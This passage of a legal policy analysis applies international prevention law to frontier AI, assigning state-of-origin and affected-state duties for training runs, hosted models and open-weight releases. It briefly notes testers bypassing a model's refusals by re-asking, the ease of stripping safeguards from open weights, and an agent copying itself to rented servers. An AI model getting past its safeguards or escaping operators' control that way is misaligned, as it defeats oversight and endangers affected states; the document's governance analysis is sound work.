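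This uncertainty mainly affects compensation. The court explained that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not it causes damage, but that a claim for reparation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the act and the injury. A host that never asked what a huge computing job was for could therefore breach its duty even if nobody could calculate its share of the harm.

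### A training run in three countries

Suppose a developer headquartered in state X plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, with 60 per cent of the computing in state X, 25 per cent in state Y and 15 per cent in state Z. The run carries a risk of significant harm to other countries, so the duty of prevention applies. The table below compares four rules for deciding who must notify the affected states.

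| Rule | Who gives notice | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Every host notifies | X, Y and Z, separately | None of the three |
| Only hosts above 20 per cent notify | X and Y | Z |
| The headquarters state leads | X | Y and Z |
| Joint notice | X, Y and Z, in one document | Nobody, unless they fail to agree |

The first rule fits existing law best, because each host has a territorial link. But the affected states might receive three incomplete notices at different times. X could finish its waiting period and authorise its part of the run while governments were still studying the notice from Z. The rule would also leave out the developer's headquarters state if that state hosted none of the machines.

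The second rule would reduce paperwork but has no basis in the 2001 articles. Z's share is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a country that hosted an entire 10²⁶ FLOP run would have to give notice even though it did less computing than Z. The power line case is a close parallel. Although only about 15 per cent of the line was in Austria, the CJEU still required Austria to ensure an assessment.

If X, the headquarters state, leads, the affected states can contact a single government, the one best able to question the developer. But if X gives no notice, no other state has to warn them. The three states could agree that X would act for all of them, but their agreement could not remove the rights of countries that had not accepted it. Y and Z should therefore remain responsible if X fails to give notice.

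Joint notice would be the most useful because one document could describe the model, all the sites and the protection of the weights at each. But any participant could delay it. If Y and X were rivals, for example, Y might refuse to describe its data centre in a document that X would read. To limit such delays, the states could set a deadline after which each must give notice separately.

The best arrangement would combine these rules. X would coordinate a joint assessment, and Y and Z would check the parts about their own sites and give notice themselves if the joint process failed. This matches the International Law Commission's wording, under which joint compliance adds to each state's individual duty rather than replacing it.

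### How a developer could avoid a threshold

The 20 per cent rule would be easy to evade. If the developer moved 5 per cent of the computing from Y to Z, each would have exactly 20 per cent, and only X would have to give notice. If it divided the run equally among five countries, none would exceed the threshold or have to warn the affected states, even though the model and the total amount of computing would be the same. With a 10 per cent threshold, the developer would only need to use ten countries instead of five.

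A threshold in FLOP has the same weakness if each government counts only the computing in its own territory. Suppose X, Y and Z all require an assessment for runs of at least 10²⁷ FLOP. The whole run reaches that figure, but the part in X comes to only 6 × 10²⁶, so none of the three laws would apply. The solution, which the CJEU adopted for the power line, is to measure the entire project and apply the duty in each country that hosts part of it.

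A developer could also divide the work over time. It might describe 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of initial training in X and 10²⁶ FLOP of later training in Z as separate projects. To prevent this, governments would have to add up all the computing that goes into the same model, including later training the developer has already planned.

Because distance between sites still hampers training, it may be simpler to move the entire run to one country with weak rules than to split it among several. Pipeline companies can also avoid a country, but only within limits. When Estonia refused to let Nord Stream AG survey its waters for the planned extension, every remaining route passed through Finnish, Swedish and Danish waters, according to Langlet. The Baltic has no high seas, so the company still had to cross those countries' zones. A developer has far more countries to choose from and does not have to connect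 two fixed points.

If the headquarters state also had a duty, such a move would be less useful, because the developer would remain under that state's authority. The developer could incorporate elsewhere, but moving its owners, managers and senior researchers would be harder. A test that considered both nationality and effective control, as the seabed rules do, would therefore be harder to avoid than one based only on place of registration.

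Requiring notice from every host state also becomes impractical when training is spread widely enough. In a run over the public internet, a country's only link might be one volunteer's computer, and its government could neither learn much about the model nor stop the training. A rule could reasonably exempt states that host less than a small minimum share of the training, as long as some state always had to give notice. If no host reached the minimum, the duty could fall on the headquarters state or, if the project had no headquarters, on the host with the largest share.

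## Hosted services and open weights: how release changes the state of origin

A training run produces a file of weights, and most of the later danger comes from what people do with that file. The states of origin for the training run do not automatically remain states of origin after release, because offering, publishing and running a model are separate activities that may take place in other countries. Which states qualify after release depends largely on whether the developer keeps the weights or publishes them.

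### Hosted services

A developer in state A offers its model through a data centre in state B. A customer in state C gives a task to an agent built on the model, and the agent damages a computer in state D. State D is the affected state, and states A, B and C each have a link to the activity.

| State | What happens there | What its government can do |
|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | Staff decide who may use the model and on what terms | Order the developer to monitor use, suspend the customer or withdraw the model everywhere |
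| B (data centre) | The model runs | Inspect the site or stop the service there |
| C (customer) | The customer gives the instructions | Question or prosecute the customer |

B is a state of origin for running the model because the computing takes place in its territory. But it may have that role only briefly, since the developer can send the customer's next request to a data centre in another country, and a long task might use machines in several. An order from B stops the service only in B.

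A's authority over the developer stays the same wherever the requests go. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve its safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model. A's legal link is still its jurisdiction over the developer, but these controls make that jurisdiction effective, because A can stop the model in every country with one order to one company. If the staff who monitor customers and suspend accounts work in A, they arguably carry out part of the service there too.

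The 2001 articles suit this arrangement well. Under Article 6, a state of origin must require its authorisation for a hazardous activity and for any major change that may increase the risk or alter its nature. If a developer authorised to offer a chatbot later wants the model to run code on customers' networks, A should examine the service again. If the developer breaks the conditions, A must take appropriate action, which may include ending the authorisation, and for a hosted service this removes the danger.

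The state of origin is less clear when a cloud company holds its own copy of the weights and sells access to its own customers. The developer may not know who those customers are, so the cloud company's home state may be better able to have an account suspended. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address a similar problem in a footnote. When a customer adjusts a model through the developer's online interface, it may be unclear which of them has modified it, and the Guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. The same test would help identify which company, and therefore which government, can still intervene.

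C's duty is narrower. C must not knowingly let the customer attack other states from its territory, but it may learn of the attack only when D complains. C can punish that customer but cannot withdraw the model from anyone else.

### From publication to use

When a model's weights are released openly, the power to prevent harm passes from one state to many. The table traces a model that a developer in state A uploads to a public repository, a website where anyone can download files.

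| Step | Who acts | Which state can still prevent harm | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer | A | Forbid or delay the upload, or set conditions |
| Mirroring | Other repositories and volunteers | Each state with authority over a repository | Order the removal of that copy |
| Download | Anyone | The repository's state and the downloader's | Require identity checks or block a site, while other sources remain |
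| Modification | Anyone with a copy | The state where that person works | Regulate or prosecute, if it finds out |
| Use | The user, perhaps through a hosting company | The states where the user and the machines are | Stop the machines, or make the hosting company check its customers |

A has the most power before the upload and far less afterwards. AISI describes the loss of the developer's safety options as permanent, because people can redistribute their copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. The repository's state could limit the spread by having the file removed almost immediately, but once other sites have copies, each government can remove only the copies it can reach.

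The developer still has rights under the licence, the contract that sets the terms of use. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) distinguishes permissive licences, which allow almost any use, from custom ones that add conditions. For example, Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable-use policy, and Google stated in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma models that it might restrict use remotely. Lambert notes that many of these conditions have not come before a court. Even a valid condition would help only against users the developer could identify, and would hardly deter someone already planning a crime.

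Some users may not need to modify the model. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times. If a developer has trained a model to refuse more firmly, anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Governments have another opportunity at the final step, because the largest open models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, and the state where that company operates could require it to check customers and watch for attacks,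 much as A could with a closed model.

This opportunity does not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer chips match frontier performance within a year. Open-weight models are also becoming cheap to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model Anthropic had released five months earlier. A government looking for unusual spending or electricity consumption would not notice such use.

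### Where people use open models

The spread of open models affects how many states could be involved. In a 2026 survey of developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were more widely used than closed ones in every region except South America and Western Europe.

Open models have also become popular, as shown by traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by volume of text had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. That was the first month in which an open model received the most requests.

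Neither source shows which countries the models run in. The survey groups countries into regions, and one of its tables divides 1,411 respondents among eight of them, with no column for Africa. OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes people who run models on their own machines. Download counts would not show where models run either, because one download can supply a whole company and a single user may download the same file many times. A government that publishes weights or permits their publication should therefore assume that people will run them almost anywhere.

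### Three ways to assign the role

Under one possible rule, publication is the hazardous activity, so A remains the state of origin for everything people later do with the weights. This rule is attractive because A was the only state that could have prevented all of those uses at once. The developer also published the model knowing that it could not choose who received it.

But A would then have a continuing duty that it could not perform, because it cannot inspect copies abroad and ending an authorisation would not affect them. The International Law Commission also wrote that a state of origin does not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. A can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, but perhaps not that somebody will combine the model years later with a tool that did not exist when A assessed it. The rule would also excuse the state from whose territory an attacker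 ran the model. If the harm depends on the attacker's own decision, A could also raise the objection about intervening decisions.

Under the opposite rule, every state where someone runs the weights becomes a new state of origin, and A no longer counts as one. This fits the 2001 articles' emphasis on territory and works well when a hosting company runs the model in a large data centre. It works badly for private copies, because a state of origin is supposed to authorise the activity in advance and assess its risks, which is hardly possible for a file on somebody's own computer. Since due diligence depends on what a government could reasonably know and do, there might be a hundred states of origin, none of which had failed in its duty.

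This rule would also place the burden on governments that had no say in the release. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, observes that for most governments accountability matters most when a system is deployed, particularly where they have little insight into its development or influence over it. Oweke previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries would gain little from a rule that shifted responsibility for a model onto them and away from the government that allowed its publication.

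Under the third rule, A is the state of origin for publishing the weights, and each state where people run them is a state of origin for that use. This is the best reading because Article 2 defines the state of origin by activity, and publishing weights is a different activity from running them. A has to assess the release beforehand. Afterwards it should still do what it can, such as passing on new information about the model's abilities and acting against dangerous users in its own territory. The other states have to take reasonable measures concerning hosting companies and users in their territory.

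For example, a gang in state F might download the weights, remove the safeguards, rent servers from a local hosting company and shut down a hospital in state G. G could complain only to A if publication alone counted, and only to F if use alone counted. Under the combined rule, G can ask A what it did before the release, and ask F how it regulated the hosting company and whether it ignored any warnings. Neither state's failure would excuse the other.

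However, G's claim against F would be stronger than its claim against A. The attack comes from F's territory, so G could rely on the rule against knowingly allowing such attacks if F knew about the gang. G would probably need to base its claim against A on the broader and disputed duty of due diligence, because the gang itself decided to attack.

### Why notice has to come before publication

If a state of origin discovers an affected state only after a factory has opened, late notice can still lead to better filters or a temporary closure. Once a model's weights are published, notice cannot change the release. It may help other countries repair their software, but it is too late for them to ask for stronger safeguards, a delay or a hosted service instead. The assessment, the notice and any consultations therefore need to take place before the weights are published.

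The 2001 articles allow six months for a reply. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models show that this is a long time in AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking each leading open model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

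Open models trail by longer on other measures, especially for hacking. AISI used 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks, which lacked the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Measure | Date | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
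| General index (Raschka) | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

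The larger gap on private tests suggests that public test scores overstate the ability of open models. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so their lead over the public may be longer than his figures show.

A six-month wait could therefore last as long as the gap or longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. If Moonshot had waited another six months, the model would have been about eight months behind on release. Developers would resist such a delay, and a government that wanted its companies to compete would be tempted not to classify the release as hazardous. A shorter period would be more realistic, and the articles allow one if the affected states reply sooner.

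Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open models undercuts attempts to limit access to the best closed ones. Someone could similarly object that notice of a model's release achieves little if another company will soon publish an equally capable one. This objection is strong for a model weaker than those people can already download, but much weaker for one that would be the most capable open model, since even a few months of preparation can matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A software maker that knew such a model was coming could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

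Closed models also provide a general warning, since an ability that appears in one will probably appear in an open model within months. But a government cannot tell from this which model is coming, when, or with what safeguards. Only the developer and the developer's own government can supply that information in advance.

### The EU's rule for models on its market

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates supply to the EU market, wherever the developer is. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is normally the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

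In its guidelines, the European Commission counts both offering a model as a hosted service and uploading it to a public repository as ways of placing it on the market. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, which suggests a possible way to identify the state of origin for training projects without a conventional headquarters. Free supply can also count, provided it takes place in the course of a commercial activity. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) warns that academics who upload models may come under the Act too, even if they work outside the EU, because its research exceptions do not clearly cover publication.

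The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce that risk, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. Foreign providers also need a representative in the EU. The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, but not for models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement with fines began on 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

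A developer can stay out of the EU market to some extent by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU when it supplies a model to another company abroad. If a company nevertheless builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes the provider. The Act also does not cover personal, non-professional use. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, points out that malicious individuals therefore fall outside it and can only be dealt with later, under criminal law. The Act can thus impose duties on a company in Beijing that supplies a model to Europeans, but none on a hobbyist in Brussels who misuses it.

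The EU's authority over foreign providers does not make its member states the origin of a model trained and published elsewhere. The EU regulates these providers because they supply its market and may harm people there. If exposure to harm were enough to make a state the origin, every affected state would also be a state of origin and would have a duty to warn itself.

An EU member state does not become a state of origin for a training run in China just because Europeans may later download the weights. A developer's home government might argue that it does, on the grounds that jurisdiction includes any activity that international law allows a state to regulate, and the EU regulates foreign developers. But the EU mainly regulates the supply of models to its market. A member state could still be a state of origin for a service that runs on its territory and harms Brazil, for instance.

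The duties also involve different parties, since the AI Act requires a company to inform the European Commission, while the law on prevention requires one state to inform another. If Brazil is at risk, the developer's home government must still warn it, even if the developer has already notified the Commission.

### When someone modifies the model

If A is responsible for publication and other states for later use, a problem arises when someone modifies the model in between, because the modified model may be more dangerous than the one A assessed. A similar question arises for companies under the AI Act. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

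If a model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modification that uses 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the original training compute, would need more than 33 times as much compute to cross it. Yet a modification this small may be enough to remove the model's safeguards.

The test can also produce odd results for larger models. If the original model was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold for a modifier is about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the model poses systemic risk and the modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute was used to train it, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a hundred times lower.

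The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently meet its test, which it called mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold partly to treat large and small models equally, and did not design it to detect the removal of safeguards. The Commission justified duties for those who make large modifications by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such changes would affect the risk. This reasoning suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of small and common changes, including attempts to remove safeguards. A government assessing a planned publication should also anticipate these effects and test the model with its safeguards removed.

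The one-third test would be a poor boundary for the state of origin, because a change that takes little compute can create a serious danger, while one that takes a lot may only teach the model another language. Article 6 of the 2001 articles is a better basis, since it requires authorisation for any planned change that may turn a harmless activity into a hazardous one, regardless of the compute used. Under that rule, if a company strips the safeguards from a powerful model and offers the result to the public, the state where it does so would be a state of origin for the new release. If an anonymous individual makes the change, that state may learn of it only after the new version has spread, so only the first publisher's government can reliably act in advance.

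## Identifying the affected states when the harm could reach anyone

A hosted model can reach a computer in any country with an internet connection, and people can run published weights almost anywhere. Even so, the way a model could cause harm often narrows down which states it puts at risk. Except for harms such as a contagious disease, which endangers every country, the risk may be limited to certain states. For example, a flaw in one type of industrial controller endangers only the countries that depend on that controller.

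### What makes a state an affected state

Article 2 of the 2001 articles does not limit the number of affected states or require them to share a border with the state of origin, so every other country could be an affected state at the same time.

The definition of an affected state depends on where the harm occurs, which can include places outside the state's territory, such as its ships and platforms on the high seas. If an AI agent disabled a cargo ship's navigation system in mid-ocean, the ship's flag state would count as affected. The victim's nationality is not enough. If an intrusion wrecked a Japanese-owned factory in Brazil, the harm would be in Brazil. Japan might take up the company's claim under the separate rules on diplomatic protection, but it would be an affected state only if significant harm also threatened Japan itself.

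Whether a state counts as affected does not depend on its distance from the developer. In discussing due diligence, the International Law Commission quoted Lord Atkin's judgment in the 1932 British case *Donoghue v. Stevenson*. He said that in law your neighbours are the people your act affects so closely and directly that you ought reasonably to have them in mind. This idea suits AI well because it concerns foreseeable effects. A developer whose agent can take over a certain controller should have in mind the towns that rely on that controller, even towns on another continent.

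### Following each harm pathway to the places at risk

A government can draw up its list of affected states in four steps:

1. Describe the harm pathway in enough detail to say what a country must have for the harm to occur there, such as a particular type of computer.
2. Find out which countries have it.
3. Judge whether the harm in each country would be significant.
4. Record which countries it could not check, instead of assuming that they are safe.

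The table applies this method to three pathways. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

| Harm pathway | States to start with | Evidence that singles out a state | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Those with vulnerable systems, or with people who depend on them | Operators there use the vulnerable product; a planned task connects an agent to systems there | The model has many users there; the model is good at hacking in general |
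| Contagious pathogen | Every state | Someone plans an experiment or threatens a release there; the disease needs an insect or animal that lives there | The state has few flights from abroad, which may only delay the disease |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Every state, including the state of origin | Copies of the system are running there; the system has access to infrastructure there | The developer has an office there |

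**Cyber intrusion.** Suppose a hospital in state E keeps its patient records on a server in state F, which belongs to a cloud company from state G. An agent deletes the records, and the hospital has to cancel operations. E is an affected state because patients suffer there. F may be one too, since the agent damaged property in its territory, but the damage may not be significant if the company can repair the server in an hour. G has the weakest claim because one of its companies has only lost some business. An assessor who looked up only the server's location would find F and miss E, so it is better to identify the people who depend on a system first and then locate the machines.

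The list of affected states can also change as testing proceeds. If tests show only that a model is good at finding unknown flaws, nobody can say which products are in danger, and almost every state with important systems online belongs on the list. Once the model finds a flaw in a particular product, the product maker's sales records or update logs may show which countries use it.

A contagious disease can travel with people to any country, while a toxin endangers mainly the places where someone might release it.

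Health systems affect how much harm each country would suffer. Suppose a disease infects 200,000 people in each of two countries, and kills 0.5 per cent of patients who receive hospital care and 2 per cent of those who do not. If everyone receives care in the first country and nobody does in the second, 1,000 people die in the first and 4,000 in the second. Both are affected states whatever the strength of their health systems, but the second needs an earlier warning, and perhaps help with medicines and equipment.

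If a loss of control is limited, the list of affected states may still be short. For example, if an agent copies itself to rented servers in three countries, the assessor can start with those three and add the countries whose systems the agent could attack from there. In the most extreme case, where nobody can stop a highly capable system, the assessor has no good reason to leave out any state, even one without an AI industry. The state of origin would suffer too, but it is not legally an affected state, because transboundary harm means harm in another state.

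### Why dividing the expected harm is misleading

Suppose an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people around the world. The expected number of deaths is 100, or roughly half a death for each of the world's about 190 states. A government might conclude that no particular state faces a significant risk and that it therefore has nobody to notify.

This conclusion is wrong because an average of half a death per state conceals a low probability of disaster, which the definition of risk expressly includes. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining case the average state loses about 5,300 people.

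Dividing the risk among states also makes a danger seem smaller the more widely it is spread. If the same disaster could strike only two foreign states, with 50 expected deaths each, both would clearly belong on the list. If it could strike 190, none would be listed, although the total would still be 100 expected deaths. The CJEU rejected a similar calculation when it refused to let Austria consider only its own short section of a power line.

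A better method is to ask first whether the activity carries a risk of disaster abroad, counting all the foreign victims together, and, if it does, whether the particular state would suffer significant harm if the disaster happened. On this test, the average state in the example is clearly an affected state.

The test has some support in Article 1, which applies the condition of risk to the activity as a whole. But Article 2 requires a risk of significant harm in the affected state's own territory, and a state of origin could rely on this to exclude small countries. If the million deaths were spread evenly over eight billion people, a country of 100 million would lose 12,500 and an island state of 100,000 about 12. The state of origin could argue that the island faces a very low probability of significant but not disastrous harm. The International Law Commission meant its threshold to exclude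 such risks, so that the duties would not apply to "virtually any activity".

The best answer to this objection is that the island would have to live through the whole disaster. Its supplies of food and medicine might fail, and the countries that would normally send help would be dealing with their own dead. Its exposure should therefore include the effects of the whole event, not only its share of the deaths. But this argument works only for disasters. If it also applied to minor harms, a 1 in 10,000 chance of brief website failures in 190 countries would require 190 notices.

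Small risks can also add up. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (2025) found that a risk of significant harm may come from the combined activities of several states, even if each state's share is hard to identify. If developers in various countries carried out 100 independent activities like the one in the example, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 per cent.

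### Naming particular states or warning all of them

When the list is uncertain, the state of origin can either notify the states it has identified or treat every state as affected.

Naming particular states allows the notice to be specific, but it may miss some victims. For example, resellers may have supplied the vulnerable controller to countries that do not appear in the maker's records. Those countries would learn of the danger only if the state of origin discovered its mistake or they detected the problem themselves.

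Notifying all states avoids the need to identify the affected ones, but the notice may be too vague to be useful. The International Law Commission observed that states need to know how the activity might harm them. A waterworks could not learn what to repair from a letter warning 190 governments that a model "may assist cyberattacks". Each government might assume that others would respond, and the six-month response period could pass without a reply. If many governments did respond, the state of origin could face too many consultations, because any affected state may request them.

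Sending technical details to everyone could also be dangerous, since some governments might exploit a flaw before others had repaired it. Article 14 lets a state of origin withhold security and industrial secrets but requires it to share as much information as the circumstances allow. According to the commentary, this includes a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm.

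The best solution is to send every state a notice with the general description, and to send the states that the evidence points to a technical notice as well, with the details they need to protect themselves. If an assessor traced a controller to 43 countries but could not obtain the resellers' records, those 43 would receive both notices and all the others only the general one. A government that received only the general notice could check its own waterworks and ask for the details if it found the controller there.

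The 2001 articles let states choose how to notify one another, and the commentary on later exchanges of information suggests using international organisations when many states are involved. For a pathogen, the World Health Organization would be a natural choice, but it is less clear which body should pass on warnings about AI in general. Article 13 also requires states to inform the public at risk, including people abroad, and to find out their views. Publishing a summary of the risk assessment would be a sensible start.

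The state of origin could decide which states need a detailed notice by asking whether their replies might change the precautions. The International Court of Justice linked the duty to notify and consult to cases where doing so is necessary to determine the appropriate preventive measures. For example, a country with vulnerable controllers could say how long repairs would take, and the developer could delay the release until they are finished. But the state of origin should not use this test to decide whether to warn a state at all, because it cannot always predict which replies will be useful.

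### Obligations owed to all states

Climate change is the clearest example of a harm that every state helps to cause and every state suffers, though the International Court of Justice noted that they do so to very different degrees. The Court reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". It concluded that the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm from greenhouse gas emissions is an *erga omnes* obligation, which each state owes to the international community as a whole. The Court reached this conclusion without trying to list the affected states.

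Any state, injured or not, may therefore invoke another state's responsibility for breaching this duty. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reports that scholars see this as the first time the court has accepted that an *erga omnes* obligation has this consequence.

But injured states, and those that the breach specially affects, can demand more than others:

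| Demand | Injured or specially affected state | Any other state |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the breach | Yes | Yes |
| Promise not to repeat it | Yes | Yes |
| Pay reparation to the state making the demand | Yes, if it proves the damage and its cause | No |
| Pay reparation to the victims | Yes, for its own loss | Yes, but only on behalf of the injured state or others whom the duty protects |

The court found that the customary rules on responsibility are the same whatever the category or status of the injured state, so a state does not acquire a separate set of rights merely because it is vulnerable. If the same approach applied to a pandemic, a country with weak hospitals might suffer more damage, but it would have to prove its claim in the same way as any other country.

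An affected state is one at risk, perhaps before anyone has broken a rule, so it is not necessarily an injured state, which can complain of a breach. A state can be both before any physical harm occurs. If the state of origin breached a binding duty to notify a particular state, that state could arguably call itself injured already, though it could not claim compensation for damage it had not suffered.

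The right to invoke responsibility may not include the right to sue. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, describe a disagreement about this in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a case under the Genocide Convention. In 2022, the International Court of Justice held that any party to the convention could bring proceedings over an alleged breach. Judge Xue dissented, partly because she distinguished the duties a state owes from the procedural rules on who may bring a case. Even on the majority's view, the court also needs jurisdiction, which depends on the consent of the states involved.

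### Whether AI threatens a global commons

If AI risk were similar enough to climate change, the duty to prevent it might also be *erga omnes*. The closest model is the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution from a learned society of international lawyers. When there are "plausible indications" that a proposed activity may harm the environment of these areas, a state must make sure that someone assesses the risk before the state permits the activity. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must take timely steps to notify all other states. Any state may invoke the responsibility of a state that breaches these duties.

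In 2023, Brunnée and Schrijver, who led the work on the resolution, had left open whether a state must notify every other state when an activity threatens a commons. The resolution settled that question, at least for the institute. Its procedure would suit many AI risks because the state of origin does not have to identify each victim before giving notice. However, the resolution is not a treaty, and it covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. It also defines the environment in terms of natural elements such as water, air, soil, plants and animals.

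Most of the harm people fear from AI would occur inside states, because nearly all hospitals, power stations and servers are in some state's territory. A disease might cross the high seas with a ship's passengers, but the deaths would still occur mainly on land. Brunnée and Schrijver treated sea-level rise in the same way. If a country loses land because of foreign emissions, the ordinary rule on transboundary harm applies, even though the emissions caused the damage through a commons.

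Some writers count the internet and software as commons. Brunnée and Schrijver mention this idea in a footnote but restrict their work to the environment. They point out that states have consistently resisted legal concepts that would make resources in their territory "common". The resolution would cover AI only in unusual cases, for instance if someone used a model to design an organism that spread among fish on the high seas.

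A better argument for an *erga omnes* duty would rest on the values the duty protects, not on a commons. The duty to prevent genocide is *erga omnes* for this reason, and a 2005 resolution of the same institute linked *erga omnes* obligations to "fundamental values of the international community". Preventing a global pandemic or the loss of control of a powerful AI system would protect human life on a similar scale, so a duty to do so could plausibly have the same status.

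The climate opinion does not, however, establish an *erga omnes* duty over AI. The court's conclusion concerned greenhouse gases, and it emphasised that the climate risk comes from activities in all states. Most frontier AI training, by contrast, takes place in a few. There is also little state practice to support such a duty. Even for commons such as the high seas, Brunnée and Schrijver found little concrete practice on the duty to prevent harm. A government that claimed an *erga omnes* duty over AI today would be proposing to extend the law.

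Whether the duty is *erga omnes* may matter less for the gravest risks. If a disaster could cause significant harm in every country, every country other than the state of origin is already an affected state and can ask for notice in its own right. An *erga omnes* duty would mainly help states that cannot show such a risk to themselves, such as a country that does not use the vulnerable controller but wants the state of origin to obey the rules.

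### States that are both origin and affected

A state can be the origin of one activity and affected by another. If states A and B each have a frontier developer, A is the state of origin for its own developer's model and may be an affected state for B's. Each should notify the other, and the 2001 articles contain no exception for states that create similar risks themselves.

A's own conduct would still matter in consultations. Article 10 lists factors for balancing the two states' interests, including the standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities. The International Law Commission thought it might generally be unreasonable for the affected state to demand much higher standards than it applies itself, though it did not consider this factor conclusive. If A lets its developers release models without safety tests, it will struggle to insist that B require them. A country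 with no AI developers may have no standards of its own, but it can point to regional or international ones where they exist.

When several states host a training run, it makes more sense to consider each host's part separately, so that a state can be both a state of origin and an affected state. The Nord Stream countries took a similar approach when they notified one another. Suppose X, Y and Z share a run, and poor security at X's site exposes Z to an attack with stolen weights. Z is the origin of the risk from its own site and affected by the risk from X's. If the run were treated as a whole, X might argue that Z cannot be an affected state, because Z is itself a state of origin and transboundary harm means harm in a state "other than the State of origin".

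Without an international duty, a state of origin may not be careful enough even when its own people are also in danger, because most of the victims may live elsewhere. In the example of the million deaths, a state with 4 per cent of the world's population would suffer about 40,000 of them if they were spread evenly. A government that considered only its own citizens would count 4 expected deaths instead of 100, while its economy might receive a large part of the benefit from the model. Article 10 therefore requires both sides to weigh the advantages for the state of origin against the potential harm to the affected state.

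### What a state can do if nobody notifies it

A state that has received no notice can ask for it under Article 11, but its request needs to rest on more than what the commentary calls "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". Suppose state H hears that a foreign developer will publish a model's weights in two months. A good request would include the developer's announcement, test results showing that its previous model could break into industrial controllers, and a list of the waterworks in H that use such controllers.

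H does not have to prove that it is in greater danger than other countries, because a worldwide danger can also give it reasonable grounds for a request. Several states may hold the same belief, so a group of small countries could share the cost of collecting evidence and submit their requests together.

H can make the request without accusing the state of origin of breaking the rules. That state may have assessed the model in good faith and found no risk to H, in which case the International Law Commission saw the request as a call for a "second look". If the state of origin still believes it has no duty to notify H, it must explain why within a reasonable time and document its reasons. If H is not satisfied, it can insist on prompt consultations. While these continue, the state of origin must, where appropriate, grant a request to suspend the activity, which for open weights would mean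 delaying the upload. But Article 11 sets no fixed deadline for the first reply, and two months might pass before the consultations begin.

Where secrecy prevents disclosure, the articles provide for an impartial fact-finding commission. The commission could examine the developer's test results and tell H whether they supported H's concern, without revealing the confidential details. People in H could also turn to the courts of the state of origin. Under Article 15, that state may not deny them access to its procedures because of their nationality, where they live or where the injury might occur.

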